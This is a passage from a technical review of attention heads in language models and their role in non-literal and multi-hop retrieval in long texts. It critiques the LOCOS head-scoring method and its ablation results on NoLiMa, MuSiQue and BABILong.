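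Some heads may push towards "Yuki" wherever they read, for instance because they favour certain tokens in general. To cancel this out, the method subtracts what an equally long stretch of the remaining text contributes on average. For a needle of $n$ tokens in a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\Phi_t^{+} = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{needle}} \phi_{t,j} \qquad\qquad \Phi_t^{-} = \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}$$

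The head's score is the average difference over the set $A$ of all steps at which the model writes a correct answer token:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\left(\Phi_t^{+}-\Phi_t^{-}\right)$$

Only trials that the model gets right count towards the score.

The table applies this to a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text. The numbers for head G come from the appendix, and the other three heads are hypothetical.

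| Head | Push from the needle | Total push from the other 2,988 tokens | Same, adjusted for length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G: reads the needle and writes towards "Yuki" | 4.7 | 58.3 | 0.23 | 4.47 |
| H: pushes towards "Yuki" equally from everywhere | 0.2 | 49.8 | 0.20 | 0 |
| I: pushes towards "Yuki" only from outside the needle | 0 | 58.3 | 0.23 | −0.23 |
| J: reads the needle and writes against "Yuki" | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

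### Disabling the selected heads

Gema and colleagues tested six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion. They scored the heads on one-hop NoLiMa questions, using texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens with the needle placed at ten depths. They then disabled between 5 and 50 of the top-scoring heads and tested each model on 800 other NoLiMa trials.

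To disable a head, they replaced its query with its average query from 50 trials. The head can then no longer select what to read by content, and its attention spreads roughly evenly over the text. Its OV circuit stays intact. So although the method selects heads partly by what they write, the ablation removes their ability to find the right place to read.

The outcome measure is ROUGE-L, the length of the longest sequence of words that the reply shares with the correct answer, divided by the length of the answer. When the answer is a single name, this is close to marking the reply right or wrong. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

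| Heads disabled | Top 5 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copy-paste heads found with an ordinary needle test | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copy-paste heads found with NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

The intact model scored 0.401, and disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. With the 50 highest-scoring heads disabled, about 4% of the total, it never produced the right name. Four of the other models also fell to nearly zero with 50 heads disabled, and Qwen3-32B fell to 0.077.

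Copy-paste heads contribute somewhat to performance on NoLiMa. Disabling 50 of them lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 27%, more than disabling any number of random heads did. But without them, the model kept most of its ability to answer these questions.

Gema and colleagues take the rise to 0.428 as a sign that the copy score picks irrelevant heads when applied to NoLiMa. The rise is too small to show much, because with 800 trials and a score near 0.4, chance alone would typically move the result by almost 0.02.

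Qwen3-8B's score with no heads disabled is also low for such short texts. It apparently missed more than half of the questions, so the experiment concerns the minority it could answer.

### Why the copy score drops on NoLiMa

The highest copy score of any head fell from 0.97 on the ordinary needle test to 0.03 on NoLiMa. According to Gema and colleagues, this is because the question's wording makes the token a head attends to rarely match the token the model writes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the needle does contain the name the model has to write.

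Part of the drop may come from how Wu and colleagues defined the score. They divide the number of copied tokens by the length of the needle, which works when the reply repeats the whole needle. A NoLiMa reply is only a name. If the name is two tokens long and the needle twelve, a head that copied the name perfectly would score 2/12, or 0.17. If Gema and colleagues kept this definition, the shorter reply alone could account for roughly sixfold of the thirtyfold drop they observed.

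The rest of the drop suggests that few heads attend most strongly to the name while the model writes it. But a head can still copy the name with a smaller share of its attention. Head D in the earlier example put 30% of its attention on the matching token and had a copy score of zero. LOCOS would count that 30% if the head wrote towards that token.

Gema and colleagues prove that LOCOS and the copy score agree on an ordinary needle test if a head simply copies what it reads, different tokens have unrelated output vectors, and the head concentrates its attention on one position. A head that meets only the first two conditions is still a plain copying head, and it would score well under LOCOS but could get a copy score of zero. The two methods may therefore select different heads partly because LOCOS is less strict about attention, and not only because it finds heads that do something other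 than copying.

### How much the OV circuit adds

Gema and colleagues replaced $\phi$ with the attention weight $\alpha$, keeping everything else the same, to measure what the OV circuit contributes to the selection. This attention-only version compares a head's attention to the needle with its attention to an equally long stretch of text elsewhere.

With 50 heads disabled, Qwen3-8B scored 0.148 using the attention-only selection and 0.000 using LOCOS. For Qwen3-32B, the scores were 0.346 and 0.077. LOCOS also lowered the score more in Gemma-3-12B, while the two selections had about the same effect in Qwen3-14B and OLMo 3.1. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only selection lowered the score more. With 20 heads disabled, the model scored 0.118 under that selection and 0.369 under LOCOS, and the attention-only selection still had the larger effect with 50 disabled.

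On Qwen3-8B, about half of the advantage over copy-paste heads remains when the score doesn't measure what heads write. That half comes from dropping the requirement that the most-attended token match the answer and from comparing the needle with the rest of the text. This agrees with CompressKV's finding that a looser attention score picks more important heads than the copy score does.

The OV circuit mainly makes the selection more reliable, as Gema and colleagues conclude. In the abstract of the conference version, they make the stronger claim that it takes fewer ablations to cause a collapse with LOCOS heads than with "every attention-based baseline". That is true only if the attention-only control doesn't count as a baseline.

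The exception may arise because $\phi$ measures only a head's direct effect on the output and ignores how later layers might strengthen, cancel or transform what the head writes. Gema and colleagues therefore tried a tuned lens on Gemma-3-27B. A tuned lens uses a learned correction for each layer to estimate what the model would output from its state at that layer. It closed much of the gap when they disabled many heads. When they disabled only a few, however, removing the heads it picked did less damage than removing those picked by ordinary LOCOS, so the exception remains partly unexplained.

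*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) reports a similar relation between attending and writing when a model that reads images has to find the right one among several. Heads selected by attention and heads selected by what they wrote formed related but distinct groups, and the model depended most on the heads that met both criteria. LOCOS favours such heads because $\phi$ multiplies attention by the strength of the writing.

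### Is the result circular?

LOCOS selects heads that raise the score of the correct answer. Disabling such heads should lower that score whether or not they retrieve anything, so the collapse on NoLiMa might result from how the researchers chose the heads.

To test whether any strong push towards the right answer matters, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores. They describe these as heads that push strongly towards the right answer, but mainly from text outside the needle. The model's scores stayed close to the baseline and to its scores with random heads disabled.

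The control is weaker than it looks, because a negative score has two possible causes. The head may push towards the answer from outside the needle, like head I in the table, or it may read the needle and write against the answer, like head J. Gema and colleagues acknowledge the second case in one of their proofs. That case is probably more common among strongly negative scores, because the length adjustment makes contributions from outside the needle very small. In a text of 3,000 tokens it divides them by 249, so a head that pushes only from outside would need a total push of 249 to score −1, whereas a head that writes against the answer from the needle needs a total of only −1. Disabling heads that write against the answer should, if anything, help the model find the right name.

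The negative heads may also be less influential. In all six models, a few heads had large positive scores and the great majority were near zero. A better control would use heads whose total push from outside the needle matches that of the top LOCOS heads.

Altering only the queries in the ablation gives some protection against circularity. A head that pushed towards "Yuki" no matter where it read would still do so after the ablation, so a head loses its contribution only if that contribution depends on reading the right place. The selected heads therefore probably do read the needle, but this doesn't show that they locate it, since earlier layers may have supplied the information that directs them there.

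### Facts and arithmetic

Another worry is that the selected heads may matter for everything the model does. Gema and colleagues tested this with short questions that need no search through a text: which country a city belongs to, popular facts such as who the mother of Jesus is, and sums such as 47 + 23. Disabling LOCOS heads left accuracy on these questions near the baseline, while NoLiMa scores collapsed.

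One group of NoLiMa needles states that a character is an engineer living in some city, and the question may ask who has been to that city's country. The control's city questions require the same link between city and country. The models could still make this link after the ablation, so losing that knowledge is unlikely to explain the failures on NoLiMa. The sums show that the models could also still read numbers from a short prompt.

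To compare methods, Gema and colleagues subtract the relative loss on the short questions from the relative loss on NoLiMa:

$$DS(k) = \frac{R_0 - R(k)}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P(k)}{P_0}$$

$R$ is the NoLiMa score with $k$ heads disabled, $P$ is the average accuracy on the short questions, and the subscript 0 marks the intact model. A result of 1 means that disabling the heads reduced the NoLiMa score to zero without lowering accuracy on the short questions. LOCOS reached the highest peak in all six models.

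This comparison largely repeats the main result. Disabling 50 copy-paste heads in Qwen3-8B lowered its NoLiMa score by 27%, so the heads' $DS$ could not exceed 0.27 unless the model's scores on facts and arithmetic improved. Their $DS$ would be low even if they did nothing but retrieve. Because the prompts for facts and arithmetic are short, they also don't show whether the ablation harms other work with long texts. Having the model summarize or continue a 5,000-token story would test this better than arithmetic.

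### The same heads on an ordinary needle test

If LOCOS finds heads that specialise in reworded questions, disabling them should not lower the score on the ordinary needle test. Gema and colleagues disabled the heads they had selected on NoLiMa, then ran both NoLiMa and the ordinary test. The NoLiMa score fell faster in every model, and the gap widened as they disabled more heads. But the ordinary score also fell in five of the six models.

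They conclude that some of the selected heads write towards the answer in both tests, and others do so only when the question doesn't share words with the needle. The results are compatible with this, but the steeper fall on NoLiMa has simpler explanations.

One difference is the length of the answer. An ordinary reply repeats much of the needle, so a damaged model that gets only some of the words right can still receive part of the ROUGE-L score. A NoLiMa reply is one name, which leaves little room for partial credit. Induction heads can also help the model continue an ordinary reply, but there is almost nothing to continue in a NoLiMa reply.

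The other explanation is that the ordinary test is easier. When the question repeats the needle's words, a model probably has several ways of finding it, and disabling some heads leaves the other ways intact. Qwen3-8B often failed NoLiMa even with every head active, so a small loss could make it fail every time. The heads could then have the same function in both tests.

Disabling LOCOS heads doesn't produce a contrast like the one that separated token induction heads from concept induction heads. NoLiMa's direct questions would allow a fairer comparison because they keep the needle, the answer and the scoring the same. If the selected heads matter specifically for non-literal retrieval, disabling them should reduce performance more on the question about Dresden than on the one about the opera house.

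### How a head could read "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki"

Gema and colleagues write that these heads synthesise an answer from the meaning of the needle. That can't be literally true of their main example, which pairs Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, because Modarressi and colleagues assigned the names at random. The head must be passing on a name that earlier layers stored at the position of the words "Eiffel Tower".

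Another of their examples, a head that reads "Paris" and writes "France", would really change the meaning. NoLiMa never requires this, because its answers are always names from the needle. Testing this ability would take questions such as "In which city does Yuki live?"

A LOCOS head could therefore be copying the name from the name's own token, or reading it from another token where earlier layers have stored it. The published scores don't distinguish between these because they add up the contributions from all of the needle's tokens, including the name. The method computes a separate value for every position, so splitting the total would be straightforward.

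Research on how models keep track of who did what offers some evidence for the direct route. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie", followed by a question about one item.

"Who loves pie?" is the case most like NoLiMa's usual word order, because the answer comes before the word that identifies it. Causal attention therefore lets "pie" hold information about Pete, but not the reverse. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, what "pie" holds is mainly a pointer to "Pete" and not the name itself:

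1. While reading the list, the model stores a pointer to "Pete" at the position of "pie".
2. When the question mentions "pie", the model picks up the pointer from the earlier "pie" and passes it on to the last position.
3. At the last position, the model follows the pointer back to "Pete" and reads the name there.

They tested this in Gemma 2 2B by taking the model's state at the last position of one prompt and inserting it into another that did not contain the first prompt's answer. If the state already held the answer, the model should still give it. The model did not give it when they inserted the state just before the layer where it retrieves answers, but did when they did the same one layer later. The earlier state thus seems to hold a pointer to the answer, which has nothing to point to in the new text. The pointer also had no effect when they blocked the last position from attending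 to the answer's token.

If models answer NoLiMa questions the same way, "Semper Opera House" holds a pointer to "Yuki", and the head that writes the name reads it at "Yuki". The last step would then be copying the answer, and the model would need the association with Dresden only to pick up the pointer. However, the questions in these experiments repeat a word from the list, and the models are not the ones that Gema and colleagues tested. The pointer might also matter less in texts with few people to distinguish.

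Other work supports the route through a relay. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes "gather" heads, which condense a stretch of text into one token, and "aggregate" heads in a later layer, which read these summaries and select the relevant one. In an example from *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), a list contains the line "scallops:50". A gather head moves information about the word and the number to the line break, and when the model is asked about scallops, an aggregate head reads the 50 from there.

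NoLiMa's needles would suit this arrangement, because Modarressi and colleagues put a line break after each one. A head could read "Yuki" from the line break, or from the last word of the landmark, without attending to the name. The copy score would miss such a head, but LOCOS would find it as long as the token it reads lies inside the marked needle. Even then, the head might only be passing on a name that another head had copied to that token, which is still a form of copying.

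*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) shows, on a different task, how to check what a head carries. It examines heads that write towards a name occurring twice in a prompt. The researchers left the prompt unchanged but replaced the value a head read at the name's first mention with one for a different name. A head that carries the name should then write the new one, while a head that only detects repetition should be unaffected. In models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, all five leading heads passed the researchers' test for copying.

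The same method would work on NoLiMa. A researcher could run the model on the needle once with Yuki and once with Ana, then replace only the values at "Semper Opera House" in the first run with those from the second. If a LOCOS head began to write "Ana", it would be getting the name from the landmark. If it still wrote "Yuki", it would be getting it from somewhere else, most likely the name's own position. Until someone runs this test, "non-literal retrieval head" is more a hypothesis about what these heads do than a description of observed behavior.

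### Late layers

Most of the selected heads are in the last part of the model. Within each layer, small groups of heads share keys and values, and Gema and colleagues list the layers of the ten highest-scoring groups.

| Model | Layers in the model | Layers of the top ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 29–34 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 30–38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 54–62 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 41–53 |
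| OLMo 3.1 32B | 64 | 27–57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 0–47 |

A score for direct effects on the output favours late layers, because fewer steps remain to change what the head wrote. To check for this bias, Gema and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on prompts without a usable needle, replaced one head's output at a time with its output from a normal run, and measured how much the right answer recovered. This measure includes effects that pass through later layers. The top ten heads were again mostly in late layers, but only two of them in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in LOCOS's top ten. LOCOS thus identifies a set of heads that the model depends on collectively, but it is much less reliable for ranking individual heads.

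The heads it picks in the first layer of Gemma-3-12B are especially doubtful, and restoring them one at a time had little effect. In that layer, each position holds only its own token, so a head has no access to what the question was about. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a similar case in the first layer of a small four-layer model. Judged by its direct effect, one head seemed to favour "bottom" over "top" at the end of a sentence about a cupboard. But its apparent contribution hardly changed when the researchers gave it input from unrelated text, so it couldn't have been responding to the sentence. Subtracting the push from outside the needle should remove some false contributions of this kind, though perhaps not all. Gema and colleagues suggest that the first-layer heads could also be real contributors for which other heads compensate.

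Most LOCOS heads are in late layers, but Tran and colleagues could rank passages almost as well without the second half of a model's layers. If NoLiMa works in a similar way, the model has usually located the needle before most LOCOS heads act, and these heads then turn the located fact into a name as the last step.

The attention-only control cannot replace the missing test of the query-focused heads that Zhang and colleagues propose, because it measures attention while the model writes the answer. Some LOCOS heads may also help with the search. According to the appendix, the ablation replaced these heads' queries at every position in the text, including the question, so part of the damage may have occurred before the model began its answer.

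### Successful answers in short texts

Much of the decline on NoLiMa happens in texts longer than 5,000 tokens, the longest that Gema and colleagues tested. They also used only one-hop questions and scored heads only on trials that the model answered correctly. Their results therefore concern the heads a model uses when it succeeds in a fairly short text and don't explain why it fails in a long one.

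The formula for $\phi$ could help a researcher find out. They could take the heads that work at 2,000 tokens and measure them again at 32,000 on the same questions, including those the model gets wrong. If the heads attended less to the needle but their push per unit of attention stayed the same, the problem would be where they attend, as the attention-dilution account predicts. If they still attended to the right tokens but pushed less towards the name, the information stored at those tokens would have to be weaker or different. Testing the direct question too would show whether a shared word prevents the loss. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

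## Lookups that need more than one step

The NoLiMa experiments with disabled heads used only questions one association away from the needle. Researchers call harder questions "multi-hop", but use the term in two senses.

A **latent hop** is a step that the model takes from its own knowledge. To answer "Which character has been to the state of Saxony?" from a single sentence that mentions the Semper Opera House, the model needs two latent hops, from the opera house to Dresden and from Dresden to Saxony. A **chained lookup** combines two or more passages. *Read the Route* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where did the author of Princeps Pastorum die?" One passage identifies the author as Pope John XXIII, and his biography gives his place of death. The question doesn't mention John XXIII, so only the first passage shows that the biography is relevant.

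Adding a sentence to the text can turn a lookup that requires the model's own knowledge into one it can solve by chaining two sentences. Banerjee and colleagues did this by adding a sentence stating that cappuccino contains milk.

### Latent hops in short and long texts

Modarressi and colleagues report separate NoLiMa scores for one-hop and two-hop questions. The models in the table all date from 2024.

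| Model | One-hop, base score | One-hop, 32K | Two-hop, base score | Two-hop, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 79.8 | 99.3 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.7 | 56.2 | 96.7 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.8 | 55.1 | 94.9 | 39.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.5 | 45.2 | 84.0 | 10.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 83.3 | 27.5 | 93.6 | 7.9 |

The second hop adds little difficulty by itself. In short texts, Gemini and Mistral even did better on two-hop questions than on one-hop questions. At 32K tokens, they did worse on the two-hop questions, a reversal that missing knowledge can't explain.

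Attention dilution could explain why two-hop questions fail at shorter lengths than one-hop questions, if a more remote association gives the needle a smaller advantage in attention score over the other tokens. Llama 3.3 70B fell below 85% of its base score between 1K and 2K tokens on two-hop questions and between 8K and 16K on one-hop questions, so the usable text was 4 to 16 times longer with one hop. In the dilution formula, that corresponds to a difference of about 1.4 to 2.8 points in the needle's attention score. This estimate is calculated only from accuracies, since nobody seems to have measured the attention scores for the two kinds of question.

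Search by embeddings has similar trouble with the second hop. In the longest haystack Banerjee and colleagues searched, a small share of the lines was enough for one-hop questions, but for two-hop questions the search had to return over 202,000 characters, about a fifth of the text.

### Writing out the association

A model that writes out its reasoning can supply words that the question lacks, such as "vegan" for the question about brandade. For the question about Saxony, writing "Dresden" removes one hop, and then writing "Semper Opera House" gives the model a word match that helps it find the needle. Llama 3.3 70B had almost no trouble with questions that contained such a match, even at 32K.

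Modarressi and colleagues tested this by asking Llama 3.3 70B for a short explanation before its answer.

| Length | One-hop, answer only | One-hop, explanation first | Two-hop, answer only | Two-hop, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 90.3 | 95.6 | 70.7 | 82.4 |
| 8K | 84.1 | 91.1 | 57.4 | 70.1 |
| 16K | 73.2 | 82.6 | 42.7 | 56.7 |
| 32K | 56.2 | 60.6 | 25.9 | 34.3 |

As in the tests by Banerjee and colleagues, explanations helped more on two-hop questions than on one-hop questions. But two-hop scores with explanations were still below one-hop scores without them, by 8 points at 4K and 22 points at 32K. If the explanations had reliably supplied "Dresden", the two-hop scores should have at least matched those one-hop scores. The prompt that asked for explanations also warned the model that it might have to infer the answer, so some of the gain may come from the warning.

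Modarressi and colleagues think explanations give only limited help because the questions are already simple. Each contains a single clue and can't be broken down further. A model can tell from the question about Princeps Pastorum what to look up first, whereas the question about Saxony contains nothing else to look up.

The direction of the association probably matters too. Each needle keyword in NoLiMa points to one question keyword, but a question keyword can point to many possible needle keywords. The Semper Opera House is in only one state, but a model that starts from "Saxony" has to guess which of the state's many landmarks to write down. The prompt allowed it three sentences, or at most 192 tokens. Food questions leave less to guess, because people have only a few common reasons for not being able to eat fish. Explanations should therefore help more with food than with places, and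 a breakdown of the scores by type of needle would test this.

Models trained to reason at length can try more candidates. Modarressi and colleagues tested three of them on the ten hardest question-needle pairs.

| Model | Base score | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, answer only | 98.3 | 55.5 | 37.2 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, explanation first | 97.1 | 73.0 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 10.1 |
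| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 99.9 | 91.4 | 75.5 | 49.4 | 20.7 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 98.8 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 25.5 | 18.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.9 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 60.1 | 31.1 |

The DeepSeek model is the most useful comparison, because DeepSeek made it by training Llama 3.3 70B on the output of a reasoning model. The training almost closed the gap to the base score at 4K, but the model still scored only 20.7 at 32K. The comparison puts Llama at a slight disadvantage, because its mistakes helped determine which pairs counted as hardest. On the other hand, the reasoning models had only 1,536 tokens for reasoning and answer combined, so some may have run out before naming anyone.

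These results date from early 2025, and newer reasoning models do much better on related questions. In the evidence-citing version of NoLiMa, GPT-5 was nearly perfect on two-hop questions even at 1 million characters, and did better there than GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering. But the two models differ in other ways, and this version doesn't use the ten hardest pairs, so it's unclear from these scores how much of o1's decline better reasoning would prevent.

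Asking for citations also raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points between 300,000 and 900,000 characters, though it did not help GPT-OSS-120B. Banerjee and colleagues gave the models an example format that puts the line numbers before the answer, so a model that follows it has to pick a place in the text before it names anyone. The number it writes also matches the label on the needle's line, which may give copying heads a literal match to follow.

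### Selecting passages for chained lookups

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, like Claude Sonnet 4.5, had little trouble combining pairs of facts such as those about Himalaya Inc. and its smart wearable. They were right at least 98% of the time at every length up to 1 million characters.

Zhang and colleagues tested more realistic material, using questions from LongMemEval and CLIPPER that need several passages from texts of 90,000 to 120,000 tokens. They selected the passages with their query-focused heads, which they had found on 70 questions that each needed one passage. When Llama 3.1 8B answered from the selected passages alone, its accuracy on both tests was more than 10 points higher than when it was given the whole text.

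Comparing these heads with other ways of selecting passages shows how much of the gain is due to them. The table gives accuracy with the smaller of the two selections Zhang and colleagues tested. Stella is an embedding model.

| Passages selected by | LongMemEval, Llama 8B | CLIPPER, Llama 8B | LongMemEval, Llama 70B | CLIPPER, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 48.8 | 37.9 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
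| Stella | 50.9 | 38.8 | 56.3 | 65.9 |
| All attention heads | 58.4 | 43.8 | 43.0 | 71.0 |
| Query-focused heads | 59.5 | 46.5 | 64.2 | 76.7 |

With the 8B model, using all heads worked nearly as well as using only the query-focused ones, so shortening the input must account for much of the improvement. The choice of heads mattered far more with the 70B model on LongMemEval.

Sometimes the main difficulty was reasoning about the passages rather than finding them. On CLIPPER, the heads of Llama 3.2 3B selected 87.9% of the relevant chapters, compared with 95.5% for the heads of the 70B model. But the 3B model then judged only 24.0% of the claims correctly, close to the 25.2% it had scored with the whole book, while the 70B model judged 76.7% correctly. This is closer to what Du and colleagues found with their recited problems than to the pattern on NoLiMa.

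Good rankings show that the heads' attention carries information about which passages matter, but not that one lookup leads to the next. If a question mentions two events, the heads may attend to a passage about each one separately, without needing an intermediate result. The rankings also don't show that the model relies on these heads to answer such questions, and Zhang and colleagues masked the heads only on the ordinary needle test.

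### Disabling heads on chained lookups

Gema and colleagues disabled the top 50 of a different group of heads, those that LOCOS selects for writing towards the answer, and tested the models on two benchmarks not used in the selection. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. In the BABILong tasks they chose, the model has to say where an object is after people have carried it from place to place, so it must connect, for instance, who picked up a football with where that person went.

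Across six models and two benchmarks, MuSiQue and BABILong, disabling LOCOS heads lowered accuracy by at least 0.10 in 8 of 12 cases. Disabling random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 in 11 of the 12. With its LOCOS heads disabled, Qwen3-8B fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. The other models generally lost less.

Heads found on questions with a single needle also matter when the answer depends on several passages. This doesn't show that they are specifically involved in chaining. The model has to write an answer however many steps a question takes, and LOCOS selects heads for writing the answer. Damage also compounds across steps. If a model with some heads disabled could complete each lookup half the time, it would complete two in a row only a quarter of the time, even if both lookups used the same heads in the same way. Researchers can split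 MuSiQue questions into single steps, so they could test each step separately with the same heads disabled to see whether chaining suffers more than this arithmetic predicts.

Disabling copy-paste heads had mixed effects. On MuSiQue, it did more harm than disabling LOCOS heads in both Gemma 3 models and in OLMo 3.1. On BABILong, it slightly raised accuracy in Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo 3.1. Gema and colleagues suggest that MuSiQue draws on both literal and non-literal retrieval. The form of the answers may also contribute, since a MuSiQue answer is often a name of several tokens that the model has to copy exactly, while a BABILong answer is a common word such as "office".

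HotpotQA questions also need several facts from the text, and *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* uses them to study how retrieval heads change during the reply. For these experiments, Lin and colleagues dropped the copying requirement and scored each head at each step by the share of its attention that went to the supporting facts, excluding attention to the start of the text and to the most recent tokens. Different heads scored high at different steps. In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the high-scoring heads of each step did more harm than masking the same number of heads from a fixed list or at random.

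The active heads also changed from token to token in the magic-word test, which has only one fact to fetch, so this result need not mean that one group of heads fetches the first fact and another fetches the second. The score pools all the supporting facts, so it can't be used to tell which fact a head was reading. The comparison also favours the momentary set, for the same reason as in the magic-word test.

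The momentary heads had only a modest advantage in a practical test. Lin and colleagues showed the model only short stretches of the text that five chosen heads attended to. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the right answer 45.6% of the time when a small trained network predicted the heads for each step, compared with 39.8% for a fixed set of five and 27.2% for random heads. The fixed set did better in Llama 3.2 3B (42.8% against 38.4%), and the difference was under two percentage points in the other three models.

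### Special heads for later steps, or the same heads again

The best evidence for heads dedicated to later steps comes from *Think Parallax* (2025), which describes a system for searching knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. Removing three groups of heads had a negligible effect on one-hop questions but lowered performance by 0.262 on questions with three or more hops. However, these heads belong to a system built to search graphs, so they may have little in common with the heads of a language model reading ordinary text.

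In language models, there is better evidence for reuse. Liu and colleagues looked for heads that connect a description in the question, such as "the author of Princeps Pastorum", with the entity it refers to. For a word $t$ in the question and an entity $e$ that the passages mention at positions $M_e$, they measured the share of a head's output that comes from those mentions:

$$s_h(t,e) = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_{j\in M_e} o_{t,j} \right\rVert}{\left\lVert \sum_{j} o_{t,j} \right\rVert}$$

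As before, $o_{t,j}$ is what the head writes at $t$ after reading position $j$. The researchers kept the eight heads in Qwen3-4B that best picked out the right entity on 600 automatically generated questions, and called them addressing heads. All eight are in layers 18 to 22 of 36.

They then disabled these heads on 304 two-hop MuSiQue questions. Each question had two versions, one that described the linking entity and one that named it. The prompt contained the two relevant passages and four others.

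| Heads disabled | Link described | Link named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 62.5% |
| 8 addressing heads | 19.7% | 53.6% |
| 8 addressing heads, only at the words of the description | 27.0% | not applicable |
| 8 random heads from the same layers | 36.1–38.1% | 59.5–61.2% |

Naming John XXIII gives the question a literal match with his biography, so comparing questions with and without the name comes close to the paired test that is missing for the other kinds of head. Disabling the addressing heads lowered the score by 20.4 points when the question described the link and by 8.9 when it named it (95% confidence interval for the difference: 3.9 to 19.1). But the name also removes a step from the question, so the comparison doesn't show whether the heads make up for the missing word or carry out the extra lookup. The description usually contains a literal match too, such as "Princeps Pastorum",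 which appears in the passage that identifies the author.

In the third row of the table, the researchers disabled the heads only at the words of the description, and most of the damage still occurred. The model therefore works out much of the link while it reads the question, before it writes anything.

The same eight heads also handled longer chains, which have two linking entities in three-hop questions and three in four-hop questions. Among the entities the question didn't name, the heads' top five included every link for 79.8% of three-hop questions and 75.6% of four-hop questions. Each link tended to score highest at the words that described it. Liu and colleagues found the third link of four-hop questions in the top five 85.0% of the time when they used the scores at every word of the question, and 36.2% of the time when they used only the last word. These figures describe what the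 heads attend to and write, but the ablation covered only two-hop questions, in one small model with short prompts.

An attention head runs only once at each position, so it can't use its own result for a second lookup there. The model has to do the second lookup at another position, in a later layer, or after generating some text. Using different words for different links gets around this limit on reusing a head.

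Fu, Do and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionRetriever*, found signs that later layers handle the later steps of a lookup. They split MuSiQue questions into sub-questions and ranked the paragraphs by how much attention they received from the question in each layer of Llama 3.2 3B. Earlier layers tended to favour the paragraph for the first sub-question, while later layers ranked the paragraphs for the dependent sub-questions higher. Because each layer has its own heads, this would be evidence against the model simply reusing the same heads for every step. But Fu and colleagues averaged over all the heads in a layer and disabled none. The paragraph for the first sub-question probably also shares more words with the question than the later ones do, so the shift could reflect a move from literal matches to weaker ones instead of a sequence of steps.

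Reuse of the same attention head is easiest to see when a model writes out its reasoning. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count similar records scattered through a long text. When the models answered without written reasoning, certain heads spread their attention over all the records. When they reasoned in writing, they listed the records one by one, and heads attended mainly to the next record to be listed. In an example from Qwen3-8B, one head was followed over three successive steps. Of the attention it gave to the records, 92%, 89% and 90% went to the next one.

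Disabling the heads that did this most strongly raised the failure rate on the next item by 60 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 80 points in Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Disabling random heads from the same layers raised it by 10 and 6.7 points, respectively. The Qwen group was large, at 128 heads, but the result shows that the model's repeated lookups depend on heads of this kind.

Once the list was complete, the model no longer needed the original records. Erasing its internal representations of the records left Qwen's accuracy at 97%, whereas erasing those of the list reduced it to 1%. A written intermediate result could help with a chained question in the same way, by giving the same heads a new word to search for. The counting task doesn't test this directly, because finding one record doesn't depend on the contents of another, and all the records have a similar form that the question mentions.

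Each additional lookup in a long text is another chance to fail. If each lookup fails independently with probability $\gamma$, a model completes all $N$ lookups with probability $(1-\gamma)^N$. Shan and colleagues found that written reasoning improved average accuracy by 28 to 63 points in the 12 groups of models they compared, but that accuracy still fell when a long text contained many records.
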